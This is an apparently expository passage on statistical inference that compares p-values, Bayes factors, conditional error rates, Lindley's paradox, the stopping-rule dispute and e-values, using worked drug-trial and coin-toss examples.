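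Fisher had discussed the same conflict in 1956, using a test of whether the stars are scattered at random over the sky, which gave a p-value of about 1 in 33,000. He said that if a very high prior still left the hypothesis with a high posterior probability, this would express only a reluctance to accept the result. Mayo reads him as concluding that the data would also count against the prior. This is sensible when the prior is itself a claim about frequencies, such as the share of star fields that are random, because evidence can refute such a claim.

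### Lindley's paradox

The conflict is most severe in large samples. For any fixed p-value, however small, the posterior probability of a point null approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided the prior stays the same. Dennis Lindley described this in 1957, and it is often called Lindley's paradox, although Jeffreys had noticed it earlier.

A convenient prior for showing this is the unit-information prior, a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. It carries about as much information as a single observation. Setting τ = σ in the formula for a normal prior gives

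BF01 = √(1 + n) × exp[−(z²/2) × n/(1 + n)].

As n grows, the exponential term approaches exp(−z²/2), while the square root keeps growing. The results below are for trials with σ = 10 mmHg and z = 1.96.

| Patients | Average rise (mmHg) | BF01 | Posterior probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 15 | 0.94 |

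The p-value is 0.05 in all four trials, but the observed average falls as the sample grows. With 10,000 patients, the null predicts an average within about 0.2 mmHg of zero, and the observed average is at the edge of that range. The alternative spreads probability over effects of 5, 10 or 20 mmHg, so it assigns very little to averages as small as 0.2 mmHg. The data are improbable under both hypotheses, but much less probable under the alternative.

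Mayo objects in *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016) that such priors make a significant result count as no evidence against the null, or even as evidence for it. Her objection is fair if the investigator wanted to know about very small effects, since the data favour an effect of 0.2 mmHg over zero by 6.8 to 1. The factor of 15 in favour of the null compares it only with an alternative under which the effect was expected to be much larger.

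A follower of Neyman can also avoid part of the paradox by lowering α when the sample is large. With 10,000 patients, a test at the 5% level is almost certain to detect an effect of 1 mmHg, so the investigator could use a much lower α and still have high power. Keeping α at 0.05 for every sample size is a habit that Neyman and Pearson's theory does not require.

### Exact nulls and nearly exact ones

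Critics often say that no effect is exactly zero. Berger and Sellke agree that exact nulls are rare and treat a point null as an approximation to a small interval around zero. According to Sellke and colleagues, the approximation is good if the interval extends less than a quarter of a standard error, σ/(4√n), on either side of zero. In the drug example, that limit is 0.8 mmHg with ten patients and 0.025 mmHg with 10,000.

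The condition weakens the paradox in practice. A cardiologist who says that a drug has no effect probably means that any effect is below, say, 0.5 mmHg. With ten patients, it makes no difference whether the null is zero or this interval. With 10,000 it does, and the calculation that gave 0.94 no longer tests the cardiologist's hypothesis. Under a flat prior, the effect has a 0.975 probability of being positive and a 0.999 probability of being within 0.5 mmHg of zero, so the drug probably has a positive effect, but almost certainly one too small to matter.

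Yin and Shi (2020), in *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability*, try to remove the conflict altogether. Their example is a city with 28,298 newborn boys (50.44%) and 27,801 newborn girls. A two-sided test of an even ratio gives a p-value of 0.036. But with half the prior probability on exactly 50% boys and the other half spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the posterior probability of an even ratio is 0.954.

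They replace the two-sided test with two one-sided tests and drop the lump of prior probability on exactly 50%. With a flat prior, the probability that the true share of boys is 50% or less is 0.018. They double this to get what they call a two-sided posterior probability of 0.036, which equals the p-value. Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, had shown that this match holds, at least approximately, for common analyses of clinical trials.

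The arithmetic is correct, but 0.036 is twice the probability that boys are not in the majority, not the probability that the ratio is exactly even. Under a flat prior, that second probability is zero both before and after the data are observed. The method is useful to someone who wants to know which sex is more common, but it is no use to someone who thinks the ratio could be exactly even.

For births, the first question is better because boys outnumber girls at birth in most populations, by about 105 to 100. That ratio also makes the original prior's lump of probability at exactly 50% unsuitable. The even spread is unsuitable too, because nobody expects a city in which 20% or 80% of newborns are boys, and spreading probability over such values produces most of the support for the null. If we keep the lump but replace the even spread with a normal curve around 50% with a standard deviation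 of one percentage point, the null's probability falls from 0.954 to 0.37.

### What would settle the matter in a given field

Whether a p-value near 0.05 overstates the evidence depends on facts that differ between fields. If many of the null hypotheses that researchers test are true or very nearly true, it is correct to place a lump of prior probability on the null, and a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence against it. If nearly every effect is real and only its direction is in doubt, the lump is a mistake, and half the two-sided p-value is a reasonable approximation to the probability of having the direction wrong, provided the study has good power.

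Extrasensory perception is one of Berger and Sellke's few examples of a null that could be exactly true. Screening experimental drugs is a more ordinary case, since many compounds do almost nothing against the disease. Hinkley, commenting on the two 1987 papers, added tests of model fit, where the null often has a high prior probability. He also thought that in many other situations researchers do not believe the null at all, so no single rule can convert p-values into posterior probabilities. An exact tie in an election, for instance, deserves no special prior probability.

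Whether a null hypothesis is "nearly true" depends on the precision of the study as well as on the subject. An effect of 0.5 mmHg is effectively zero in a trial with ten patients, where the standard error is 3.2 mmHg, but it is five standard errors in a trial with 10,000. A field of small studies can therefore have many nearly true nulls even if none of its effects is exactly zero.

Researchers can investigate whether a field has many nearly exact nulls by repeating its borderline findings with much larger samples, as the astronomers in Jeffreys's rule did when better observations arrived. The field has many if most differences of two standard errors shrink to almost nothing, and few if most keep their direction and a useful part of their size. The original p-values alone cannot show which is the case, because a p-value of 0.05 can come from a true null or from a modest real effect.

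## Attempts to make the reports agree: conditional error rates and conversion formulas

Some statisticians have tried to close the gap between Fisher's 0.021 and Jeffreys's 0.28 by changing Neyman's error rate so that it varies with the data and equals Jeffreys's posterior probability. They do this by conditioning, which means computing the rate only over data of the same evidential strength as the observed data. Others convert the p-value into a Bayes factor, or into a limit on one. James Berger has worked on both approaches.

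### Error rates for the data in hand

The trial in which a coin toss determined whether there were ten or twenty patients is a version of an example that David Cox published in 1958. In Cox's example, the toss determines which of two instruments is used, one more precise than the other. In Berger's version, the instruments have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a single measurement, x, is used to test the null that the true value is −1 against the alternative that it is 1. The most powerful test with α = 0.05 rejects the null if x is at least 0.598 on the more precise instrument or at least 2.392 on the other. It wrongly rejects 5.5% of true nulls with the more precise instrument and 4.5% with the other, for an average of 5%.

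An experimenter can report an error rate of 0.055 or 0.045, whichever applies to her instrument, and keep the same cut-offs, so the test loses no power. Lehmann's conflict between conditioning and power arises only if she also moves the cut-offs to make both rates 5%. In this example, moving them would lower the average power only from 0.450 to 0.449.

The gap is much wider in an example that Berger takes from a book he wrote with Robert Wolpert. Two observations each equal θ + 1 or θ − 1, with equal probability. If they differ, the statistician estimates θ as their midpoint. If they are the same, the estimate is one less than their common value. This procedure is right 75% of the time, whatever θ is. But someone who observes 6 and 8 knows that θ is 7, while someone who observes 8 twice knows only that it is 7 or 9. The statistician should therefore report 100% confidence when the observations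 differ and 50% when they agree. Each happens half the time, so the reports still average 75% and satisfy the frequentist principle.

To do the same in a test, a statistician needs a conditioning statistic, a number used to sort possible data by how strong the evidence is, whichever hypothesis it supports. In the estimation example, it is the distance between the two observations. Jack Kiefer and Lawrence Brown studied such tests in the 1970s and found that any statistic can serve this purpose under frequentist principles. The usual frequentist criteria gave little help in choosing one, a gap Lehmann was still complaining about in 1993.

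### How the unified test works

Berger, Brown and Wolpert (1994), in *A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test*, found a statistic that makes the conditional error rate equal the Bayesian posterior probability. Berger's 2003 paper defines the statistic with p-values. The data must have a definite probability under each hypothesis, so for the ten-patient trial the two hypotheses will be that the drug does nothing and that it raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg. The average rise in the trial is 7.3 mmHg, which gives z = 2.3.

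The researcher computes a p-value under each hypothesis. If the drug does nothing, the probability of an average rise of at least 7.3 mmHg is p0 = 0.011. If it works, the probability of an average rise of 7.3 mmHg or less is p1 = 0.19. The test rejects the hypothesis with the smaller p-value, which here is the null.

The larger p-value, 0.19, is the conditioning statistic. Only one other result shares it, an average rise of 2.7 mmHg, for which p0 is 0.19 and p1 is 0.011. Under this test, the two results count as equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions. The null's probability density is 0.0283 at z = 2.3 (7.3 mmHg) and 0.275 at z = 0.86 (2.7 mmHg). Among inert drugs that produce one of these two results, a fraction 0.0283/(0.0283 + 0.275) = 0.093 therefore produce 7.3 mmHg and lead to a wrong rejection. This fraction is the conditional Type I error rate, and also the posterior probability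 that the drug does nothing, starting from even odds.

Wolpert, in *Testing Simple Hypotheses*, proves that the two numbers always match if the likelihood ratio is continuous. The proof is short when we put it in terms of p-values, because each p-value is uniform under its own hypothesis. Suppose the larger p-value is s. If the test accepts the null, then p0 = s, which has density 1 under the null. If the test rejects the null, then p1 = s, which has density 1 under the alternative. But the null makes that result B times as probable as the alternative does, where B is the Bayes factor BF01, so its density under the null is B. Of all the true nulls with statistic s, the test therefore rejects a share B/(1 + B). Exchanging the hypotheses gives the Type II error rate, and the complete test is:

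if p0 ≤ p1, reject H0 and report an error rate of B/(1 + B);

if p0 > p1, accept H0 and report an error rate of 1/(1 + B).

In the drug trial, the test rejects the null when the average rise is at least 5 mmHg. Its ordinary α is always 0.057, but its conditional error rate varies widely with the data.

| Average rise (mmHg) | p0 | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0.050 | 0.45 |
| 6.2 | 0.025 | 0.23 |
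| 7.3 | 0.011 | 0.093 |
| 9.2 | 0.0019 | 0.015 |

An average of 5.2 mmHg is just significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But this average is only 1.2 times as probable if the drug works as if it does nothing, so the researcher who rejects the null has to report an error rate of 0.45.

The test's conclusion at a given p-value can also depend on the number of patients. In a comment on Berger's paper, Luis Pericchi kept the one-sided p-value at 0.05 in a problem with the same two hypotheses. With five patients, the test rejects the null with an error rate of 0.23. With 20 patients, p = 0.05 corresponds to an average rise of 3.7 mmHg, which is closer to zero than to 10, so the test accepts the null with an error rate of 0.07. Pericchi used the example to show that Lindley's paradox can appear even when the alternative is a single value.

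### An example worked by hand

Sellke and colleagues use a problem that can be solved by hand. A quantity x between 0 and 1 is uniform under the null and follows a Beta(1/2, 1) distribution under the alternative. The density under the alternative is 1/(2√x), which is highest near zero, and the Bayes factor is therefore 2√x. Small values of x count against the null, so p0 = x and p1 = 1 − √x. These are equal at x = 0.382, and the test rejects the null when x is at or below that value.

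| x | p0 | p1 | BF01 | Decision on H0 | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.20 | reject | 0.17 |
| 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.50 | reject | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | reject | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.73 | accept | 0.37 |

The values 0.0625 and 0.75 share the conditioning statistic 0.75, so the test counts them as equally strong evidence, though for opposite hypotheses.

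At x = 0.25, the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, yet the test rejects the null and reports an error rate of 0.5. Berger thinks this does no harm, because readers can see from the 0.5 that the rejection is very uncertain. Between 0.25 and 0.382, the test rejects the null even though the data favour it, with reported error rates of up to 0.55. The word "reject" carries almost no information in that range, so readers have to look at the error rate.

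### What each founder gains and gives up

Neyman would gain error rates that differ between z = 2 and z = 10 and still satisfy the frequentist principle, but he could no longer choose α, because the rule p0 ≤ p1 fixes the cut-off. In the Beta example, the ordinary Type I and Type II error rates are both 0.38, far higher than he would have chosen. Berger replies that nobody reports the 0.38. For anyone who still dislikes it, he suggests rejecting the null only in the usual 5% region, accepting it only in the matching region for the alternative, and announcing no decision in between. This leaves the conditional error rates unchanged.

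Fisher would see that the conditional test uses p-values to measure the strength of evidence and reports error rates that vary with that strength. But he would have to specify an alternative hypothesis. Berger suggests using a very general one when the researcher has nothing specific in mind. In 2001, he and Alessandra Guglielmi tested whether data are normal against a flexible family of distributions centred on the normal. Fisher might also have preferred to condition on the smaller p-value, since people care about small p-values. That choice works badly in the Beta example, where the reported error rate for a rejection never falls below one third, even as x approaches zero.

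Jeffreys gives up almost nothing, because the reported number is his posterior probability. He would object only to the narrow range in which the test rejects a hypothesis that the data slightly favour. Nancy Reid, another commentator, concluded that the agreement between Fisher and Jeffreys is "essentially to have Fisher acknowledge Jeffreys was correct".

### Is it a frequentist test?

Subhash Lele, like Reid, suspected that Berger had started from the Bayesian answer and adjusted the frequentist method until it gave that answer. Mayo objected that Berger had changed the meaning of "error probability". Neyman wanted to keep the rates of wrong decisions small whatever the prior probabilities, whereas a conditional rate can be 0.5. She added that if a researcher sees a conditional error rate of 0.2 and concludes that there is little evidence against the null, that conclusion is wrong 80%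 of the time by Berger's own reckoning.

Berger answered that deleting every mention of Bayes from his paper would leave a complete frequentist derivation. He is right for two point hypotheses. In the drug trial, 0.093 is a proportion of inert drugs, calculated without a prior. Mayo's point about the 80% is a good warning against treating a rejected null with an error rate of 0.2 as if it were probably true, but Berger's test does not do that. It rejects the null and reports how uncertain the rejection is.

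The choice of conditioning statistic is harder to defend on frequentist grounds alone. Fisher recommended conditioning on an ancillary statistic, which has the same distribution under every hypothesis, when one exists. In the Beta example, conditioning on an ancillary statistic leads to a test that rejects the null for x up to 0.25, with a reported error rate of √x. At x = 0.05 this rate is 0.22, compared with 0.31 for Berger's test, and both are correct conditional error rates. Berger dismisses the ancillary version because its reported Type II error rate is 0.5 for every acceptance, however strong the evidence.

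Wolpert also defends Berger's test using a criterion of Brown's, by which a test is better if it has lower error rates and distinguishes more sharply between marginal and extreme evidence. Berger's test is the best possible by that criterion when the two hypotheses are mirror images, as in the drug trial. When they are not, as in the Beta example, Wolpert shows only that no other test does better under both hypotheses at once. The main reason to prefer Berger's statistic in such cases is that it agrees with Jeffreys, which will not persuade Mayo.

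### Ranges of effects and more than two hypotheses

Few researchers test a drug against a single effect size. In 1997 Berger, Boukai and Wang extended the method to tests of a precise null against a range of alternative values. The Bayes factor then requires a prior on the effect, and this prior determines which results count as equally strong evidence. At z = 2.3 in the drug trial, normal priors with standard deviations from 2 to 50 mmHg give conditional Type I error rates between 0.21 and 0.53. Each is a true error rate for inert drugs, so a researcher cannot use the frequentist guarantee to choose which to report. The Type II error rate also depends on the true effect. Only its average, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the possible effects, matches the Bayesian figure.

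Michael Lavine raised a problem about overlapping hypotheses. His client was comparing three modes of inheritance in a plant, *Astilbe biternata*. Two of the modes count as disomic inheritance, and the data fitted one of these best and the other worst. Averaging over the two therefore gives less evidence for disomic inheritance than for the better-fitting mode alone, even though disomic inheritance must be true if that mode is. Berger replied that an objective Bayesian can reduce such problems by dividing the prior probability more carefully. He conceded that a conditional frequentist may be unable to do this, because the conditional frequentist method works well only for two hypotheses with equal prior probabilities.

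Lavine also doubted that agreement is desirable. A scientist may want to know which hypothesis contains the best-fitting value, which explains the data better on average, which has more total support, or whether the data conflict with the null enough to justify looking for alternatives. He saw no reason for one method to answer all of these questions, and Christensen took a similar view in his own comment. Berger thought each question should have its own unified method. But he admitted conditional tests are hard to extend, and expected their main use to be showing frequentists that objective Bayesian tests have some frequentist validity.

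He and others later made that case with odds in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016), which proposed reporting the odds of a correct rejection to an incorrect one. Before the experiment, these odds are the power divided by α, or about 19 to 1 for a one-sided 5% test of the drug against a rise of 10 mmHg. After it, they are the Bayes factor for the alternative over the null, which is 1.2 to 1 for an average of 5.2 mmHg and 9.7 to 1 for 7.3 mmHg. The two kinds of odds have an exact frequentist connection, because averaging this Bayes factor across all the true nulls that the test rejects gives the power divided by α.

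### A limit on the Bayes factor from p alone

A reader who has only a published p-value often doesn't know the alternative hypothesis. Sellke and colleagues therefore treat the p-value itself as the data. Under the null, p is uniform and has density 1. Under a reasonable alternative, small p-values are more common than large ones, so the density should fall as p rises. The Beta(ξ, 1) distributions have this shape:

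f(p) = ξ p^(ξ − 1), with 0 < ξ ≤ 1.

When ξ = 1 the density is flat, as it is under the null, and smaller values of ξ make p-values near zero more likely. The example worked by hand used ξ = 1/2.

Suppose the alternative is any mixture of these distributions. Its density at the observed p is then an average, which cannot exceed the highest density that any member of the family has there. To find the maximum, take the logarithm of f(p), which is ln ξ + (ξ − 1) ln p, and set its derivative with respect to ξ to zero. This gives ξ = 1/ln(1/p). Then p^ξ equals 1/e, and the highest density is 1/(e p ln(1/p)). The Bayes factor is 1 divided by the density under the alternative, so

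BF01 ≥ −e p ln p, for p below 1/e (about 0.37).

For p = 0.05, the maximum is at ξ = 0.33 and the limit is 0.407. With even prior odds, the conditional error rate is at least 0.407/1.407 = 0.289.

| p-value | Lowest BF01 | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.870 | 0.465 |
| 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.385 |
| 0.05 | 0.407 | 0.289 |
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| 0.001 | 0.0188 | 0.018 |

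Sellke and colleagues admit that their formula is biased against the null, because they chose the alternatives least favourable to it. They prefer a full Bayesian or conditional test when the researcher can specify an alternative, and recommend the formula for checking a model's fit when the researcher cannot. Sellke's *On the Interpretation of P-Values* (2017) suggests a rough estimate of the evidence against the null for tests in which real effects would typically give p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The estimate is three quarters of the formula's maximum, or about 1.8 to 1 at p = 0.05 and 6 to 1 at p = 0.01. Sellke also notes that Vladimir Vovk published an equivalent formula in 1993.

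Sellke finds that the limit works well for z-tests but can fail for small-sample t-tests, which estimate σ from the data. With normal priors on the effect, a two-sided t-test needs at least 11 patients for the limit to hold at p = 0.05 and at least 20 at p = 0.001. With four patients and p = 0.001, the evidence against the null can be more than 2.5 times as strong as the formula allows. Sellke also thinks that if researchers run a full trial only after a promising pilot, the real effects they test may cluster a standard error or two from zero, and the mixture of Beta distributions may then describe their p-values badly.

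### Jeffreys's approximation, 3p√n

In the 1930s Jeffreys found an approximation that gives a value for the Bayes factor instead of a limit. Aust and colleagues have revived it. In its simplest form, it uses the unit-information prior, but centred on the observed estimate instead of zero, which gives

BF01 ≈ √n × exp(−z²/2).

The exponential term is the smallest Bayes factor that any prior could produce. For p-values between 0.001 and 0.10, it is within a factor of 1.5 of 3p. Wagenmakers therefore proposed the following rule in 2022:

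BF01 ≈ 3p√n, for p up to 0.10.

With 100 observations, the rule converts p = 0.05 to a Bayes factor of 1.5, which slightly favours the null, and p = 0.005 to 0.15, or 6.7 to 1 against the null. The rule centres the prior on the estimate, which uses the data twice and exaggerates the evidence against the null in small samples. For the ten-patient trial with p = 0.021, the rule gives 0.20, while a prior of the same width centred on zero gives 0.30.

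In the formula, n is the effective sample size. For a comparison of two groups, this is n1n2/(n1 + n2), so a trial with 50 patients in each group has an effective sample size of 25. A reader who entered 100 instead would double the Bayes factor.

Jeffreys's general approximation, which uses the prior density at the estimate instead of an average, works only under conditions that Aust and colleagues list. The estimate must be roughly normal, with a standard error small compared with the width of the prior. The prior must be smooth and give some probability to values near the estimate. Any other unknown quantities in the model that are related to the effect must have vague priors. The p-value must also be uncorrected for multiple comparisons, because a corrected p converts to the wrong z.

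Aust and colleagues checked the approximation on 704 published t-tests. They converted each p-value to an approximate Bayes factor using a Cauchy prior and compared it with the default Bayes factor that psychologists commonly calculate with the same prior. The two differed by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples, and Jeffreys had written that an error of that size would seldom matter. In 39 published comparisons of two proportions, the one-sided p-value had no clear relationship to the Bayes factor, but the approximation again followed the Bayes factor closely.

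These checks support the general approximation, which can use any suitable prior, more directly than they support the cruder 3p√n. They do not show that the default priors suited the 743 studies, because the two calculations being compared use the same prior.

The approximation also shows that the strength of evidence from a given p-value depends on the effective sample size, whereas some textbooks call any p-value between 0.01 and 0.001 strong evidence. With an effective sample size of 8, p = 0.005 corresponds to odds of 11 to 1 against the null, which Bayesians also call strong. With 80, the odds fall to 5.5 to 1, which they call moderate. Aust and colleagues find that the two sets of labels agree well only near an effective sample size of 8, where the evidence from a given p-value is close to the maximum possible under a normal prior centred on zero.

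### Why one formula needs the sample size

The table compares the limit with Jeffreys's approximation, using the version with the prior centred on zero. The entries are BF01 values, so numbers above 1 favour the null.

| p-value | Limit, −e p ln p | n = 8 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 3.6 |
| 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
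| 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.45 |

The limit does not depend on the sample size n because the alternative can change with the sample. A p-value's distribution depends on the effect's size in standard errors, so an effect of 2 mmHg in 100 patients produces the same distribution of p-values as one of 0.2 mmHg in 10,000. At any sample size, the formula uses the alternative that best fits the observed p.

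Jeffreys's approximation keeps the same prior at every sample size, so it reproduces Lindley's paradox. With 10,000 patients, the standard error is a tenth of what it is with 100, so the prior gives about a tenth as much probability to effects within two standard errors of zero. For a given p-value near 0.05, the Bayes factor in favor of the null is therefore about ten times as large. It grows roughly with the square root of the sample size.

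Sellke considers the absence of the sample size n an advantage, because the right n is sometimes ambiguous. He also cites Bradley Efron and Alan Gous, who observed that medical scientists would be shocked to hear that p = 0.01 in a large study is barely worth mentioning. Sellke himself thinks odds of 6 or 8 to 1 are worth mentioning but do not settle the issue.

The better choice depends on why the study was large. Jeffreys's approximation suits researchers who would have expected the same range of effects at any sample size. A team that enrolled 10,000 patients to look for an effect of a few tenths of a mmHg might use a prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 mmHg. With that prior, the Bayes factor at p = 0.05 is 0.56, far closer to the limit of 0.41 than to the 15 given by Jeffreys's approximation.

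## Does it matter when data collection stopped? The dispute and the e-value

Jeffreys's approximation depends on the number of patients in a trial but not on why the team stopped at that number. A p-value depends on both. The stopping rule determines when data collection ends, and the schools disagree about whether it belongs in the analysis.

### Nine heads and three tails

Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips made one example of the dispute well known in 1976. Two researchers suspect that a coin favours heads. Each tosses it 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. The first had planned to make 12 tosses, and the second to keep tossing until the third tail.

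For the first researcher, the results at least as extreme as the one observed are 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads in 12 tosses. Twelve tosses of a fair coin can produce 4,096 equally likely sequences, and 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of them contain nine or more heads. The one-sided p-value is therefore 299/4096 = 0.073.

For the second researcher, a result is more extreme if it takes more tosses to reach the third tail. Nine or more heads come before the third tail exactly when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 tosses, 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 meet this condition, so the p-value is 67/2048 = 0.033. At the 5% level, the second researcher rejects the hypothesis of a fair coin and the first does not.

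If θ is the chance of heads, the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The numbers 220 and 55 count the possible orders of heads and tails, and the second is smaller because the last toss has to be a tail. These numbers cancel in any likelihood ratio. Under either plan, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time makes the result 4.8 times as probable as a fair coin does, and no other value of θ gives a higher ratio. By the likelihood principle, the two researchers have the same evidence.

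### The case for counting the looks

An error statistician answers that the two researchers used different procedures, which lead to wrong conclusions at different rates. This sounds pedantic in the coin example, because neither plan was designed to get a significant result. The argument is much stronger when a researcher stops collecting data because the result has become significant.

Suppose a team tests an inert drug on up to 100 patients. It calculates a p-value after every 20 and stops as soon as one falls below 0.05. Any single look has a 5% chance of a false rejection, but the chance of a false rejection in at least one of the five looks is about 14%. With ten equally spaced looks it is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%. A team that could keep adding patients forever would be certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually, because z keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed limit.

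Bayarri and colleagues discuss a common variant, in which a researcher gets a non-significant result from the first sample and then adds up to four more batches, each a quarter of the original size. They write that, for a frequentist, leaving the stopping rule out of the analysis is "no better than making up data". The standard remedy is a stricter cut-off at each look. With five planned looks, requiring p below about 0.016 each time brings the overall rate of false rejections back to 5%.

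That remedy needs a plan, which the team lacks in an example from Chugg and colleagues. A trial of 50 patients gives p = 0.10, and an encouraged boss offers to pay for 30 more. Pooling all 80 patients and recalculating p gives a wrong answer, because the team would not have recruited the extra patients if the first batch had given certain other results. Fisher's method for combining p-values fails for the same reason, since it is valid only if the team would have combined both batches whatever the first one showed.

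In a second version of the story, the boss hears only that the result is "promising" and offers the money, then withdraws it after learning that p was 0.10. The trial ends at 50 patients, as planned, but the p-value is still invalid because the boss would have extended the trial if the first 50 patients had responded differently.

### The case for ignoring them

A Bayesian finds the second story absurd, because what the boss would have done gives no information about the drug and may never be known. The mathematics supports this view. The probability of collecting a data set and then stopping is the likelihood multiplied by a factor for the stopping decisions. That factor depends on the data but not on θ, so it is the same under both hypotheses and cancels from the Bayes factor. As Bayarri and colleagues explain, stopping at p < 0.05 makes results just past the threshold more common under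 the null, but also under the alternative.

Error statisticians can reply that a stopping rule is a public fact about an experiment, which a protocol can record, and not a private intention. This is a good answer for a well-run clinical trial, but it doesn't help with the example of the boss, because no protocol covers decisions that nobody foresaw.

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended the Bayesian position with a simulation, which de Heide and Grünwald repeated and extended in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2020). The simulation generates 20,000 experiments in which the null is true and 20,000 in which it is false, drawing each real effect from the prior. Each experiment stops when the odds reach 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among experiments that end with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the null, the null is true about 3.5 times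 as often as the alternative. The odds are therefore calibrated, just as rain forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

A Bayesian who tests a point null with a Bayes factor also has a frequentist guarantee. If a drug is inert and a researcher keeps collecting data until the Bayes factor favours the alternative by 20 to 1, the chance of ever reaching that threshold is at most 5%. The guarantee does not cover a Bayesian who uses a flat prior and stops when the 95% credible interval excludes zero. That Bayesian has the same 14% error rate over five looks as the user of p-values, because the credible interval is identical to the 95% confidence interval.

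### Where default priors break the immunity

Rouder's check draws the true effects from the prior, so it means little if nobody believes the prior. Many psychologists use the default priors that software supplies for standard problems, and the default for comparing means is a Cauchy distribution. De Heide and Grünwald point out that, if the heights of maize plants have a standard deviation of one metre, this prior gives a new fertiliser about a one in twenty chance of adding six metres or more to their average height.

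They therefore reran the simulation with a fixed effect instead of one drawn from the prior. In their example, wheat grows to an average of one metre with the old fertiliser and 1.3 metres with the new one, and the standard deviation is one metre. The reported odds were slightly off when the sample size was fixed, but when sampling could stop early, the odds at the time of stopping were on average well above the true ones. A sensible prior that is slightly wrong therefore does more damage in a design that stops on a good result than in a fixed one.

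Some default priors raise a more basic difficulty because they depend on the design. One popular prior for regression changes with the doses given to the plants. An experimenter who has treated 20 pots and then three more can analyze the results so far with the prior for 23 pots or the prior for the 40 she might eventually treat, and the two priors give different answers. Rouder's check isn't defined if the prior is unknown until sampling ends.

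The coin example has the same problem. For a fixed number of tosses, Jeffreys's default prior for θ is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). With this prior, nine heads in 12 tosses favour a biased coin by only 1.08 to 1. For a researcher who stops at the third tail, Jeffreys's rule gives a prior proportional to 1/(√θ (1 − θ)). This prior is improper, meaning that its integral is infinite, and it leaves the Bayes factor undefined. De Heide and Grünwald mention this case in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), an earlier version of their paper. An objective Bayesian who follows Jeffreys's rule therefore can't say that the two researchers have the same evidence.

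Someone who truly believes a prior can ignore the stopping rule. To find out whether Bayesians believe the priors they use, de Heide and Grünwald offered a bet to several who use Jeffreys's prior for coins. The Bayesians would win 11 cents if θ, the coin's probability of heads, was within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and lose 100 cents if it was between 0.49 and 0.51. Under Jeffreys's prior, the first event is ten times as probable as the second, so the bet is favourable, but most of them refused it.

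The default Bayesian t-test keeps its frequentist guarantee under optional stopping. Its null hypothesis leaves the standard deviation unknown, but the prior on the standard deviation has a special symmetry that preserves the guarantee. The standard default test for two-by-two tables lacks this guarantee. In a simulation of the Bayesian t-test by Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues, researchers took at least 20 observations and stopped when the odds passed 7 to 1 in either direction. They missed effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more less than 4% of the time, and needed fewer observations on average than they would have with an ordinary t-test.

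### Betting against the null

E-values can control errors without a stopping rule. An e-value is the value of a non-negative statistic whose expectation is at most 1 under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. Large values count against the null. The name dates from about 2019, though likelihood ratios, the main example, are much older.

In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, Shafer (2019) explains the definition as a bet. Anyone who claims that a drug is inert should be willing to sell a payoff that depends on the trial's result, at a price equal to its expected value under that claim. A doubter pays $1 for a payoff that can never be negative, so she can lose at most $1. The e-value is the number of dollars she gets back. If the claim is true, she can't expect to make money. Shafer suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit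 attention and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

An ordinary test at the 5% level is one such bet: on a $1 stake, it pays $20 if the result falls in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. A p-value isn't such a bet, because it is known only after the result is in. If the doubter had known in advance that p would be 0.021, she could have bet on the rejection region with α = 0.021 and multiplied her money by 48. But she didn't know, and Shafer remarks that pretending she did would be cheating.

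The guarantee against false rejections comes from Markov's inequality. Let E be the e-value and α the error rate we want. The payoff is at least 1/α whenever E ≥ 1/α, and never below zero otherwise, so under the null

1 ≥ expected value of E ≥ (1/α) × Pr(E ≥ 1/α).

Multiplying by α gives Pr(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α. A researcher who rejects the null only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore wrongly rejects at most 5% of true nulls.

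### Stopping at any time

The coin shows how betting continues from one observation to the next. A bettor who suspects that it lands heads 75% of the time multiplies her capital by 1.5 after each head and by 0.5 after each tail. If the coin is fair, these average to 1, so no toss is expected to increase her capital. After nine heads and three tails, one dollar has become

1.5⁹ × 0.5³ = 4.8 dollars.

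This is the likelihood ratio from before, and it is the same for both researchers. Neither can reject a fair coin at the 5% level, because rejection requires 20 dollars. If the bettor had chosen 60% heads instead, she would have 2.6 dollars, and with 90% she would have 1.6.

Her running capital is an e-process, a sequence of e-values whose expectation is at most 1 under any stopping rule that uses only the data so far. It has this property because she reinvests her capital in a fair game, and a player can't make a fair game favorable by choosing when to leave. A sequence of separately designed e-values may lack this property, because someone could stop when one happens to be large.

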